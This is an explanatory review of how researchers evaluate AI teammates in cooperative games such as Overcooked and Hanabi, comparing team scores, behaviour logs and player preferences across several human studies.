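# Judging AI teammates in cooperative games by score, behaviour logs and player preference

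## Two games and three ways to measure a teammate

In a cooperative game, all the players win or lose together. AI researchers use such games to study how well a computer program, usually called an agent, works with a person. The person and the agent each control one player and receive the same points. Most of this research uses Overcooked, a video game about running a kitchen, or Hanabi, a card game in which players cannot see their own cards.

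Researchers judge an agent by the team's score, but they also count what each player did and ask people what they thought of their partners. The two players share one score, so it doesn't show who did the work or whether the person would want that partner again.

### Why a good player can be a poor teammate

The standard way to train a game-playing agent is self-play, in which the agent repeatedly plays with copies of itself and learns to favour actions that earned more reward. Self-play produced programs that beat the best humans at chess, Go and poker. The agent never plays with a person during training, which does little harm in a competitive game.

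Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, explain why with two small games. In the competitive game, the agent plans for its opponent's best reply and expects 3 points. If the human blunders, the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent aims for a result worth 8 to both players, which also requires the right move from the human. If the human makes the other move, both get 1, the worst result in the game. In a real cooperative game, the other move may just be another sensible way of doing the job rather than a mistake.

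To test this, they built a simplified version of Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. To serve a soup, they put three onions in a pot, let them cook for 20 time steps, transfer the soup to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup earns the team 20 points, whoever did the work. At every step a cook can move one square, stand still or "interact" with whatever is in front of it.

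The difficulty depends on the kitchen map, or layout, and the original game has five:

- Cramped Room is so small that the cooks easily collide.
- Asymmetric Advantages gives each cook a side of the kitchen that suits some jobs better than others.
- Coordination Ring is a loop, so the cooks have to agree on a direction.
- Forced Coordination separates the cooks, and neither can finish a soup alone.
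- Counter Circuit is a longer loop, where passing onions across the middle counter beats carrying them round.

Carroll and colleagues compared agents trained in self-play, agents trained in a small population of other agents, and agents trained with a model of a human. The model was a crude network that learned to copy people's moves. The researchers had recorded about 16 games between people on each layout, and the model learned from only half of them. The first two kinds of agent scored very well with themselves, but far lower with a second imitation human, which the researchers built from the other half of the recordings.

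Sixty people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, then each played all five layouts with one kind of agent. Teams with the human-trained agent scored highest on three layouts and about the same as the best alternative on the other two. Overall, the human-trained agent's advantage was statistically significant over self-play (p = .01) and population training (p < .01).

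The effect was weaker than in simulation, and it depends slightly on data cleaning. Carroll and colleagues dropped 41 game records, some because the person did nothing and many because the person seemed to be testing the agent, for instance by getting in its way. If the uncooperative games are included, the advantage over self-play just misses significance (p = .06). The researchers also suspect that people improved the self-play agents' scores by learning their quirks, which the imitation human could not do.

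In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent had learned to use only one of the two pots, and it stood waiting there while the human filled the other. In Coordination Ring, the agents usually kept to one direction and bumped into people until they gave way. Both habits work well when an agent plays with a copy of itself.

### Hanabi

The same problem is worse in Hanabi, because so much of the game is communication. *The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed the game as a test for AI and set out its rules. In the two-player game, each person holds five cards facing outwards, so that only their partner can see them. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, numbered 1 to 5. The team tries to build a stack in each colour from 1 to 5 and gets one point for each card in the stacks, so the maximum score is 25, though some shuffles make that impossible.

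On each turn a player does one of three things:

- Give a hint. The player names a colour or a number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. This costs one of the team's eight information tokens.
- Discard a card, which wins a token back.
- Play a card. If it does not fit on a stack, the team loses a life. The third failure ends the game.

A Hanabi team that loses its third life scores zero under the published rules, but many studies let it keep the points it had. This makes a large difference to average scores when partners often misunderstand each other, so averages from different papers may not be comparable.

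A game allows too few hints to describe every useful card by colour and number, so players give hints extra meaning. If a partner points at a single red card early on, a sensible player guesses that it can be played. Agents trained in self-play also develop codes, but theirs can be arbitrary and work only with a partner who knows them. Bard and colleagues found one agent that used colour hints to mean "your fourth card can probably be played", and another that used different colours to show which card to play.

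### Self-play, cross-play and strangers

A self-play score cannot reveal this weakness, since a copy shares all of the agent's habits. Cross-play can. Researchers train the same kind of agent several times from different random starting points and then pair the results with each other. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the usual definition. Let J(A, B) be the average score when agent A takes the first seat and agent B the second. The cross-play score of the pair is

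XP(A, B) = ½ [ J(A, B) + J(B, A) ]

With many agents, these scores fill a square table. The self-play score is the average of the diagonal, where each agent is paired with itself, and the cross-play score is the average of all the other cells. A large gap between the two suggests that the agents depend on habits that unfamiliar partners do not share.

Zero-shot coordination means working with a new partner from the first round, without having practised together. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the problem with a lever game. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. An agent trained with a copy of itself (self-play) settles on an arbitrary 1-point lever and gets a perfect score with that copy. Two agents trained separately have probably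 settled on different levers, in which case they score nothing together. Strangers who think it through should both pull the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one that stands out.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in Hanabi, where one training method that Hu and colleagues tested averaged 23.97 points in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play.

They call cross-play a "cheap proxy" for play with humans. An agent that cannot cooperate with a retrained version of itself will probably fail with people too, but one that can may still fail with people. Hu and colleagues had 20 members of a board game club play one game with each of two bots. The first, a strong self-play bot, had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random starting point. With people it averaged 9.15. The second came from their own method, Other-Play, which trains an agent not to rely on arbitrary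 choices such as which colour means what. That method averaged 22.07 in cross-play, and the bot averaged 15.75 with people. The cross-play scores differed by only about one point, on tests that were not quite identical, while the scores with people differed by more than six.

Overcooked has a similar blind spot. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten self-play agents on each of the original layouts. They then repeated the training with one change: each practice round began from a situation that had come up when different agents played together.

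| Layout | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Cross-play score after the changed training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Cross-play reveals almost no problems in Cramped Room. But when Gessler and colleagues tried the older agents in Carroll and colleagues' public demo, they found that a human could bring them to a standstill, even in this layout, by leaving plates on several counters. These were not the ten agents in the table.

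The improvement in the last column must come from agents seeing more situations, not from learning another agent's conventions, because no agent practised with a different agent under the changed training. Carroll and colleagues had considered whether seeing too few situations explained their 2019 results and thought it unlikely. It now seems to explain much of the trouble AIs have playing with each other. It is less clear how much it explains their trouble with people, since Gessler and colleagues measured the improvement only with AI partners.

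The standard form of cross-play seems sound as a test of AIs with other AIs. In the one game and one method they tried, Wolski and colleagues found that agents from differently written versions of the method cooperated about as well as agents from a single version (4.85 points against 4.89). Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) note in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* that researchers rarely test directly whether cross-play picks the right agent for people. Simmons and colleagues plan to test this with 100 people in a game about landing a spacecraft.

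A middle way is to build better imitations of human players. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) trained such imitations for two-player Hanabi on 101,096 games between people. They are cheap to use, and every laboratory can test against the same ones. But all the games came from one website whose players follow one family of conventions, and the imitations can't be used to measure what people think of a partner.

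### Score, log and opinion

That leaves tests with people, which provide three kinds of evidence. Researchers use the task score, the points the team earns together, to measure how much the team got done. They use the behaviour log, a step-by-step record of both players' moves, to see who did what and where things went wrong. They use stated preferences, the players' ratings, comparisons or rankings of their partners, to learn what each partner was like to play with.

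Score, behaviour logs and player preference can lead to different judgements of an AI teammate. In an invented example, two teams of one human and one AI each play a round of Overcooked and deliver four soups.

| | Team 1 | Team 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task score | 80 | 80 |
| Onions put in pots (human / AI) | 12 / 0 | 4 / 8 |
| Soups served (human / AI) | 4 / 0 | 3 / 1 |
| Collisions | 0 | 9 |

The two AI partners are equal by score. The logs show that the first did nothing and the second did a good share of the work, though it was often in the way. Many people might prefer the second, but the human in team 1 may have enjoyed running the kitchen undisturbed, and the human in team 2 may remember mostly the nine collisions. We can find out what the players thought of their partners only by asking them.

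Four soups is a realistic number. When Carroll and colleagues cleaned their recordings of human pairs, they estimated that one person working alone in Cramped Room could earn roughly 220 points in 1,200 steps. That is a little under four soups per 400-step round, so a team can reach this score even if one partner contributes nothing.

In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) analysed 23 people who each played 20 rounds of Cramped Room with the same self-play agent. The number of soups per round showed no significant change, but the humans began to deliver a larger share of them. McDonald and Gonzalez think the agent could do most of the task by itself, which would hide any human learning. They ran the study to demonstrate their software, so it is a small piece of evidence, but it found a change in behaviour that the scores alone would have missed. Scores can also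 miss differences in player preference. In Hanabi, people have clearly preferred one of two partners with whom they scored about the same.

### Asking players and arranging the rounds

The most common way to collect opinions is the Likert item, a statement or question that people answer on a fixed scale, usually of five or seven points. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) asked players to rate a single statement from 1 to 7 after each round of Overcooked, "The AI partner and I coordinated well as a team". *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) asked players how much they agreed with several statements, including "The agent frequently got in my way". Researchers can roughly check that complaint against the number of collisions in the log.

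Likert items are common in neighbouring fields too. According to *Four Years in Review* (2020), they appeared in more than half of all papers on human-robot interaction between 2016 and 2019, and experts still disagree about how to design and analyse them. One old dispute is about averaging the ratings, because a 6 is better than a 5 but nobody knows whether the step from 5 to 6 is as big as the step from 2 to 3.

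In *CooT* (2025), players ranked the agents from best to worst by dragging their pictures into order. A ranking forces a choice where ratings might tie, but it doesn't show how close the choice was. Some studies, such as *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026), collect both ratings and rankings.

People can rank partners only if they have played with several. In a within-participant design, everyone plays with every partner being compared. This also makes the comparison of scores fairer, because people differ greatly in skill and each person's scores with different partners can be compared. Carroll and colleagues used a between-participant design, in which each user played with one kind of agent. A group of strong players could therefore have raised their agent's score, and no user could have said which agent they liked best. Mixed designs are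 common. In *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), each person played with all three agents but on only one of three layouts.

When people play with several partners, a partner's place in the order can raise or lower its score, because people improve with practice and later get tired. Counterbalancing deals with this by varying the order across participants, so that no partner always comes first or last. Hu and colleagues alternated which bot came first. They also had two different people play each shuffled deck, one with each bot, so neither bot could benefit from easier cards. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* counterbalanced the order and also hid which agent was which.

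Counterbalancing spreads order effects evenly over the partners but does not remove them. A player who ranks six partners at the end of a session still has to remember what the first one was like.

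## A preference after every two rounds in Overcooked

People can compare two partners they have just played with more easily than they can rank six from memory. Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used this in a large Overcooked study, *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, by asking players after every two rounds which of their last two partners they preferred. The researchers also recorded scores and analysed the behaviour log, so the study provides all three kinds of evidence about the same agents.

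### How the agents practised

The five agents in the study used the same learning algorithm and differed only in their practice partners.

| Agent | Practice partners |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Copies of itself |
| Population play | A group of 32 agents that learn together in random pairs |
| Human-imitation | A network that copies the moves of recorded human players |
| Fictitious co-play | 96 saved agents of varying skill |
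| Fictitious co-play, experts only | The 32 fully trained agents among those 96 |

To train an agent by the new method, fictitious co-play, Strouse and colleagues, all at DeepMind, first trained 32 ordinary self-play agents from different random starting points. They saved three versions of each: one before any training, one at about half its final reward, and the finished agent. They then trained a new agent to score as well as possible with all 96 saved versions. The saved versions no longer learned, so the new agent had to adapt to them. It practised with partners that had different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise round a ring, because of the different starting points, and with weak players because the early versions were included.

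Training with weak players as well as experts greatly increased the number of soups delivered. In tests with an imitation human, the fictitious co-play agent and its partner delivered 10.6 soups on average, against 4.7 for the version trained only with experts. With untrained partners, the averages were 8.6 and 1.0.

Strouse and colleagues made the human-imitation agent by following Carroll and colleagues' method, using five recorded games between people in each kitchen. They hoped to show that fictitious co-play could do better without such recordings.

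### Twenty rounds and ten comparisons

The 114 participants, all living in the United States, were recruited through Prolific, an online recruitment service. They read the instructions, practised alone in a tutorial round and then played 20 one-minute rounds with AI partners. After every second round, they used a five-point scale to show which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly. They earned $4.00 plus ten cents for each soup. The average bonus was $6.74, or about 67 soups per person and 3.4 per round.

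In the main text, Strouse and colleagues write only that partners and kitchens came in a random sequence. If the two rounds of a pair took place in different kitchens, a player who chose the second partner may have preferred the second kitchen rather than the partner.

Both rounds in a pair very probably took place in the same kitchen. According to the appendix, the researchers shuffled the five kitchen layouts, repeated each one four times, and drew four different agents for those four rounds, so the first two rounds in a kitchen form one pair and the last two form another. They also report preferences by kitchen, which makes sense only if both partners in a pair worked in the same one.

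Each person therefore made ten comparisons, two per kitchen, for a total of 1,140. Five agents can form ten pairs, so each pair came up about 114 times, or about 23 times per kitchen.

### A tie in soups and a clear preference

The table gives the results as t values, which are differences divided by their standard errors. A value of about 2 is the usual threshold for significance. The soup column is based on more data than the preference column, so it is better to compare values within a column than across columns.

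| Comparison | Lead in soups (t) | Preference (t) | Preference (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play over human-imitation | 7.8 | 2.0 | .047 |
| Fictitious co-play over population play | 8.2 | 2.5 | .011 |
| Fictitious co-play over self-play | 12.3 | 4.9 | < .001 |
| Fictitious co-play over experts only | 14.4 | 3.0 | .003 |
| Human-imitation over population play | not significant | 3.1 | .003 |

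The fictitious co-play agent delivered the most soups with people, and players preferred it to every other agent. The evidence for its lead in soups is very strong (p < .001 in all four cases), but the evidence that players preferred it to the human-imitation agent is much weaker. Strouse and colleagues corrected the main soup comparisons for multiple testing but describe no correction for the preferences, and p = .047 would not remain significant after one.

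In the last row, the human-imitation and population-play agents did not differ significantly in number of soups, but players clearly preferred the human-imitation agent. That preference would remain significant after correction for the five preference tests.

This comparison is also the study's best argument for asking people what they prefer, because the two agents delivered equal numbers of soups and the soup count therefore can't explain the players' preference. In the other four comparisons, players favoured the agent that delivered more soups. Each soup earned them ten cents, so they may have been judging by the count alone, in which case asking them added nothing to the score.

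The t values suggest that the two tied agents really were level, and that the study wasn't just too small to separate them. The t value for fictitious co-play's lead is 12.3 over self-play and 7.8 over the human-imitation agent. The difference, 4.5, is exactly the value that Strouse and colleagues report for human-imitation over self-play. The same subtraction for the tied pair gives 8.2 − 7.8 = 0.4, less than half a standard error.

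The argument has a gap because the tie is an average over all the rounds each agent played, while the preference comes from the roughly 114 occasions when someone played with both agents in a row. The human-imitation agent may have happened to deliver more soups on those occasions, or players may have preferred it mainly in kitchens where it did better. Researchers could check by adding the difference in soups to the statistical model, or by looking only at pairs of rounds with equal numbers of soups, but the analysis Strouse and colleagues describe does neither.

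There is another hint that players weren't judging agents only by soups delivered. The experts-only agent seems to have delivered the fewest soups with people, but players preferred fictitious co-play by a wider margin over self-play than over the experts-only agent. These figures come from separate statistical models, so the comparison is rough.

Fictitious co-play was the most consistent favourite across kitchens, but players sometimes preferred another agent in Asymmetric Advantages and Forced Coordination, where the cooks have separate areas and can't get in each other's way. Perhaps players liked the fictitious co-play agent largely because it kept out of their way, which would give it no advantage in these two kitchens. The exceptions could also be chance, since players compared each pair of agents only about 23 times in each kitchen.

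### Walking and choosing a pot

Strouse and colleagues then searched the behaviour log for reasons, in an analysis they call exploratory. They began with the share of time steps in which each player moved. Two cooks cannot stand on the same square, so a cook who walks into a partner stays put, and a high share of movement may mean few collisions. The fictitious co-play agent moved in 35% of steps, and it moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination.

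Some of the players' comments fit this reading. One wrote that certain partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" and that the rest got stuck until the player moved out of the way.

But the fictitious co-play agent moved the most even in Asymmetric Advantages, where the cooks can't collide, so its extra movement there must have a cause unrelated to collisions. It may have done more work, since every soup takes a lot of walking. An agent that paced up and down would also score well on this measure, while people would score poorly because they rarely moved.

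Counting the collisions is better. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, 40 people played 35 rounds each while the software recorded every blocked attempt to move. The agent with the fewest blocked moves per soup also got the highest ratings for coordination. But dividing by soups makes this measure depend partly on the score. If two agents bump into people equally often, the one that delivers twice as many soups has half the collision rate.

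Research on robots raises a further doubt about whether the agent's movement is the right measure. *MAD-TN* (2019), a paper on measuring smooth teamwork between people and robots, reports that Hoffman showed viewers a simulated person and robot working in a shared space. How fluently the two seemed to work together was related to how long the person stood idle, but not significantly related to how long the robot stood idle or how long both were active at once. If the same is true in Overcooked, the human's waiting time would be a better measure than the agent's walking. However, someone working beside an idle robot may mind more than someone watching.

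People may not notice an improvement in timing. In *Optometrist's Algorithm for Personalizing Robot-Human Handovers* (2023), researchers adjusted how a robot handed over objects to suit each user. The timing measures improved on average, but the changes in human idle time and in delay had almost no correlation with how fluent the handovers felt (r = 0.096 and −0.092).

Strouse and colleagues also looked at kitchens with two cooking pots and measured how evenly each player used them. If p is the share of uses that go to the player's favourite pot, the measure is

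p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

A player who uses both pots equally gets 0, and a player who uses only one gets 1. The fictitious co-play agent got 0.11, which means that it used one pot 55.5% of the time. People got 0.14, which means that they used one pot 57% of the time. The other agents all strongly favoured one pot.

Strongly favouring one pot can do harm, as it did with Carroll and colleagues' one-pot agent. An uneven balance between pots is therefore a reasonable warning sign of rigid habits, but the balance doesn't measure coordination. If the human always uses the left pot and the AI always uses the right one, both get 1, the most lopsided value possible, even though they have divided the work perfectly. Two players who both get 0 may keep arriving at the same pot at the same time. To measure coordination, researchers would need to know which pot needed an ingredient at each moment and whether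 the agent went there.

Players do not always want a flexible partner, either. One participant praised partners who chose a role and stuck with it, for instance filling the pots while the participant served the soup. Balanced pot use probably doesn't explain why players preferred the human-imitation agent to the population-play agent, since both strongly favoured one pot.

### What paired rounds gain and risk

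If researchers ask players for a preference after every two rounds, instead of a ranking at the end of the session, they have to remember only the last two minutes. Each player gives many answers, and the researchers know which kitchen each answer is about. Comparisons also avoid a problem with ratings. A generous player may rate every partner 6 and a strict one may rate every partner 3, but both can say which of two partners was better.

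The previous partner may affect a player's answer. For example, a mediocre partner may seem excellent after one that blocked the way for a minute. The partner in the previous round varies at random, so this effect should mostly average out over 114 people, as should the effects of practice.

A harder problem is that the question comes so soon after the score. Players who have just earned 50 cents with one partner and 20 cents with the next remember the result as freshly as the partner, so they may answer based on their earnings even if the researchers want to know what the partners were like to work with.

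Preferences formed in one-minute rounds are first impressions. A player can notice within a minute that a partner keeps getting in the way, but may not have time to learn to work with one whose habits are odd but useful. Some later studies give players time to explore their partners before the scored rounds.

A single question about preference also doesn't show why players answered as they did. One participant wrote "I never laughed so much in my life" and found all the partners fun to play with. Fun is a good reason to like a partner, but it may have little to do with coordination.

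### Asking about fluency, preference and understanding

In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023) split the question into three. They tested their own agent, COLE, which practises most with the earlier versions of itself that cooperate badly with the others. They dropped 18 questionnaires that were incomplete or gave zero to everything, which left a final sample of 130 students.

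Each student played two one-minute games in each of the five kitchens, one with COLE and one with a rival. Each student had the same rival throughout, which the researchers picked at random from four: self-play, a population-trained agent, fictitious co-play, and maximum-entropy training, which trains a deliberately varied population. That makes about 32 students per rival. The order of the two partners varied within each pair of games, but the kitchens always came in the same order, so the students had more practice by the later ones.

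After each game the students rated the agent's teamwork, its contribution and how well they understood its intentions. They compared the two partners only once, after all ten games. So although the rounds came in pairs, the comparison relied on memory much more than in the study by Strouse and colleagues. The students had to tell the partners apart by the colour of their hats.

In the final questions, students said which agent cooperated more fluently, which one they preferred playing with, and which one they understood better. In the table, 0.5 means no preference and 1 means the strongest possible preference for COLE.

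| COLE's rival | Fluency | Preference | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Population-trained | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Fictitious co-play | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| Maximum-entropy | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

Students favoured COLE on every question against every rival. Li and colleagues interpret a value above 0.8 as a belief that COLE would do better more than 80% of the time, but the values are average ratings and can't be read that way. If the seven-point scale maps evenly onto the range from 0 to 1, the 0.68 against the maximum-entropy agent corresponds to a rating of about 5.1, where 5 means a weak preference. The same average could come from a group with strong preferences in both directions. The table has no margins of error, which matters with only about 32 people per rival.

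Splitting the question into three seems to have captured extra information, because the students didn't just give the same answer three times. For every rival, COLE's advantage in understanding was 0.07 or 0.08 smaller than its advantage in preference. Its advantage in fluency was almost equal to its advantage in preference against two rivals but clearly lower against the other two.

The fictitious co-play agent did badly here, losing to COLE on preference by more than any other agent except self-play. This doesn't contradict the earlier study, because Li and colleagues trained their own version with a different learning algorithm, and players can judge only the agent they play with. A preference for one trained agent is therefore weak evidence about its training method.

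In Coordination Ring, the maximum-entropy agent got slightly better ratings than COLE after the individual games because, as recordings showed, it always walked anticlockwise and people quickly learned to fit in with it. COLE changed its route to suit the situation, which led to more conflicts. Li and colleagues argue that the predictable route misled people into overrating both the agent's contribution and how well they understood the agent.

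That seems unfair to the students. Human teams also scored slightly higher with the maximum-entropy agent in this kitchen, so the ratings agree with the scores. An agent that always goes the same way may be a poor partner for other AIs but a good one for people, who can adapt to it. The single comparison at the end hides this because it combines all five kitchens into one answer.

### Score and preference in each kitchen

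McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, returned to asking players for a preference after every two rounds. In their first experiment, 59 people played two 45-second rounds in the same kitchen, each with a different agent, and then said which partner they preferred. They did this twice in each of five kitchens, giving 118 comparisons per kitchen. The order of kitchens and partners was random. Players had to choose one partner, so their answers do not show how strong the preferences were.

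One agent learned through ordinary self-play and the other through behaviour shaping, a method in which the agent practises with randomly changing extra rewards or penalties for delivering soups, putting onions in pots and putting soup on plates. This makes it try many styles of play and meet many styles in its partners. The researchers set the extra rewards to zero for the experiment.

| Kitchen | Delivered more soups with people | Players preferred |
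|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Behaviour shaping | Behaviour shaping |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Behaviour shaping | Behaviour shaping |
| Coordination Ring | Behaviour shaping | Behaviour shaping |
| Counter Circuit | Behaviour shaping | Behaviour shaping |
| Forced Coordination | No significant gain | No preference for behaviour shaping |

The division of work in Forced Coordination may explain the exception. One cook supplies the ingredients and plates, and the other does everything that the extra rewards affect. The AI always had the second job, so it practised only with suppliers. Because the rewards did not vary the suppliers' behaviour, the AI had little chance to learn to work with different people.

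Players' preferences matched the scores in all five kitchens, including the one where the new method brought no improvement. On this evidence alone, a researcher could have reached the same verdict without asking players which agent they preferred. The comparison between the human-imitation and population-play agents is more informative because the score could not separate them.

McDonald and Gonzalez drew a similar conclusion and designed a second experiment to separate players' liking for an agent from their success with it. This time 116 people played with three forms of the behaviour-shaping agent. Players could set the first one's behaviour, for example by encouraging it to deliver soups. They could see the second one's settings but not change them, and they could not see the third one's settings. After each round they rated their partner on a 21-step scale.

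The statistical model included the score to estimate how much players enjoyed each kind of partner when the number of soups was the same. Control over the settings added 1.39 steps of enjoyment compared with hidden settings, slightly more than the 1.23 added by each extra soup.

Seeing the settings without being able to change them made a partner seem much more predictable (by 1.76 steps) but not significantly more enjoyable (0.18). In Coordination Ring, a predictable partner had also helped people score. Both results would make sense if people value predictability mainly because it helps them do well, but the studies used different agents and neither tested this explanation directly.

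## A preparation phase and a competition phase in Overcooked

People need time to find out what a partner can do, so in two Overcooked studies, researchers at Tsinghua University divided the session into a preparation phase and a competition phase. In the first, players explored their AI partners without having to score well. In the second, they tried to score as high as they could. Researchers can then compare what a partner is like when people play freely with how much the team scores when people try hard.

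### Exploring before scoring

For *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, Yu, Gao and colleagues (2023) recruited 60 volunteers and assigned 12 to each of five kitchens. Over 90% of the volunteers had never played Overcooked.

In the preparation phase, which the researchers call the warm-up, the volunteers explored four AI agents with no time limit, then commented on them and ranked them. According to the main text, they ranked the agents by how much each had helped. The appendix describes broader criteria, including whether an agent was cooperative and comfortable to play with.

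In the competition phase, each volunteer played 24 games, three with each agent in each of the two starting positions. The researchers planned sessions of about half an hour, so a game can't have lasted much more than a minute. The volunteers had ranked the agents before this phase, so the competition scores could not influence the rankings.

Carroll and colleagues had dropped games in which people seemed to be testing the agent. Yu and colleagues set aside a separate phase for this kind of behaviour to see how the agents would perform with people who were not trying to play well.

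### Slowing the AI to human speed

A trained agent can act at every step of the game, much faster than a person can press keys. Yu and colleagues slowed the AI by inserting seven idle steps before each of its actions. In their earlier tests, players had felt uncomfortable with a much faster partner and could add little to the score.

The slowdown changes what the score measures. If a fast agent can run the kitchen almost alone, the team's score mainly reflects the agent's solo ability, and an agent that cooperates badly can still earn a good score. At human speed, the team needs both players. However, people then judge a slowed version of the agent, and their verdict may not hold at full speed.

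Slowing an agent does not guarantee that the human partner affects the score. McDonald and Gonzalez report that their Cramped Room agent, paired with a copy of itself, delivered 7.5 dishes per round at a frame-skip of five, which makes an agent choose moves less often than the game updates. They suspect that this agent hid human learning by doing most of the work. Researchers who slow an agent could check how well it scores without help by pairing it with a partner who does nothing.

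### The cook who wants tomatoes

One of the five kitchens, Distant Tomato, shows why a player's aim can differ from the score. Its two orders are a soup of three onions and a soup of three tomatoes, and a soup that mixes onions and tomatoes is worth nothing. The tomatoes are farther away, so a team that wants points should cook only onion soup.

When Yu and colleagues trained a fictitious co-play agent in this kitchen, all of its practice partners settled on onion soup, so the agent never practised with one that used tomatoes. When a human started filling a pot with tomatoes, the agent added onions and ruined the soup.

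The human's choice is poor in terms of score, but they may dislike onions (the example Yu and colleagues give) or just want to try the other recipe. A helpful partner would notice the tomatoes and bring more of them. The researchers therefore treat people's feedback as more fundamental than the score.

Their own method, hidden-utility self-play, trains an agent with partners who want different things. Each partner has a hidden reward, which is a weighted sum of events in the game:

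hidden reward = w₁ × (onions picked up) + w₂ × (tomatoes picked up) + …

The researchers drew the weights at random. For example, a partner that gains 20 points for each tomato and loses 5 for each onion will stick to tomato soup. They trained 36 such partners, each alongside a cook rewarded only for the real score, and kept the 18 whose event counts differed most. They then added 18 conventional partners and trained the final agent to earn real points with each of the resulting 36.

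With a scripted partner that only put tomatoes in pots, the hidden-utility agent averaged 278 points, while the three rival agents averaged between 16 and 23. The script is an extreme case that Yu and colleagues wrote to expose this weakness, so the tests with people are more important.

### Scores and rankings from the same players

The competing methods were fictitious co-play, maximum-entropy training and trajectory diversity, which are three ways of making practice partners differ from each other. The table gives the average score with people in the competition phase, averaged here over the two starting positions, and the agent that players ranked highest in the preparation phase.

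| Kitchen | Hidden-utility | Fictitious co-play | Maximum-entropy | Trajectory diversity | Players' favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 327 | 330 | 327 | 324 | Hidden-utility |
| Coordination Ring | 187 | 183 | 188 | 181 | Maximum-entropy |
| Counter Circuit | 157 | 123 | 136 | 109 | Hidden-utility |
| Distant Tomato | 319 | 336 | 328 | 322 | Hidden-utility |
| Many Orders | 383 | 317 | 321 | 324 | Hidden-utility |

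In Counter Circuit and Many Orders, the hidden-utility agent was the players' favourite and also earned the most points, and the behaviour log shows how. In Counter Circuit, it passed onions across the middle counter more often than the other agents did. In Many Orders, which has three pots, it took an average of 5.6 soups from the middle one, while the other agents averaged 2.0 or fewer.

The lead in Counter Circuit is less certain than it looks, because each average comes from 72 games played by only 12 people. The 21-point lead over the maximum-entropy agent is about 4.5 standard errors if each game counts as separate evidence, but less than two if each person counts only once. The correct figure is somewhere between, and the published averages are not enough to calculate it.

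In the Distant Tomato kitchen, players commonly agreed that the hidden-utility agent was the best partner, but it had the lowest average score. The gap is small compared with the standard deviations, which range from about 58 to 82 points, so it is safer to treat the four scores as equal. A researcher with only these scores would have had no reason to choose the agent that players liked best.

The log fits the players' view. The hidden-utility agent correctly added an average of 1.41 tomatoes a game to pots that already held tomatoes, and the other three agents never did. It also made fewer placements that ruined a soup (0.21 a game against 0.37 to 0.41). These counts come from the competition phase, so some tomato soup was being made even when the researchers had asked for the highest possible score.

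In Asymmetric Advantages, too, the agents scored equally but players had a clear favourite. Yu and colleagues think that all four agents had reached the highest possible score there and in Coordination Ring, which would mean the score could not distinguish them. One number in Asymmetric Advantages may be a copying error, because the hidden-utility and trajectory-diversity agents have the same average and standard deviation to two decimal places in the second starting position.

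Coordination Ring is the exception among the rankings, because players there ranked the maximum-entropy agent above the hidden-utility agent. They did so even though players complained most about partners who blocked their way and, according to Yu and colleagues, only the hidden-utility agent could make way for a human. In the COLE study, people in the same kitchen also slightly favoured a maximum-entropy agent, one that never changed direction. The two research groups trained their agents separately, so the match could be chance, but people in a narrow ring may prefer a partner with a fixed route to one that steps aside.

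### Three teammates that can chat

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Hierarchical Language Agent for Real-time Human-AI Coordination*, used the same two phases to test teammates that run on language models. Four of these researchers had also worked on the tomato study.

This version of Overcooked is harder. Players must chop ingredients before cooking them, the menu has four soups, and each order has a deadline. A soup delivered in time earns 15 or 20 points, and an expired order subtracts 5. A cooked soup left in the pot too long sets the pot on fire. Each game lasts 100 seconds. The human can give the AI instructions by speaking or typing, and the AI can answer.

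Large language models understand instructions better than small ones but answer more slowly. Liu and colleagues used one of each in their full agent. GPT-3.5 interprets what the human wants and writes the chat messages. Llama 2, the smaller model, chooses the next macro action, such as "chop lettuce" or "serve soup". A script then finds the path and carries out the individual steps.

The two rival agents each lack one of the models:

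- The slow-model-only agent uses GPT-3.5 for everything except the script's work. It took an average of 4.2 seconds to choose a macro action after a command, against 1.1 seconds for the full agent.
- The fast-model-only agent uses Llama 2 in the same way. It took 2.3 seconds, because it had to write chat messages as well as choose actions.

Liu and colleagues also built an agent without the script, leaving Llama 2 to choose every step. In a preliminary test, the agent got stuck in a corner and missed every order, so they left it out of the study with people.

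Sixty volunteers took part, 15 in each of four kitchens. Ring and Bottleneck test general cooperation. Partition separates the players completely, and only the human can serve. Quick has more orders and a faster pace. Each volunteer played at least one round with each of three agents in the preparation phase, then exactly one round with each in the competition phase, where they tried for the highest score. The volunteers ranked the agents after both phases.

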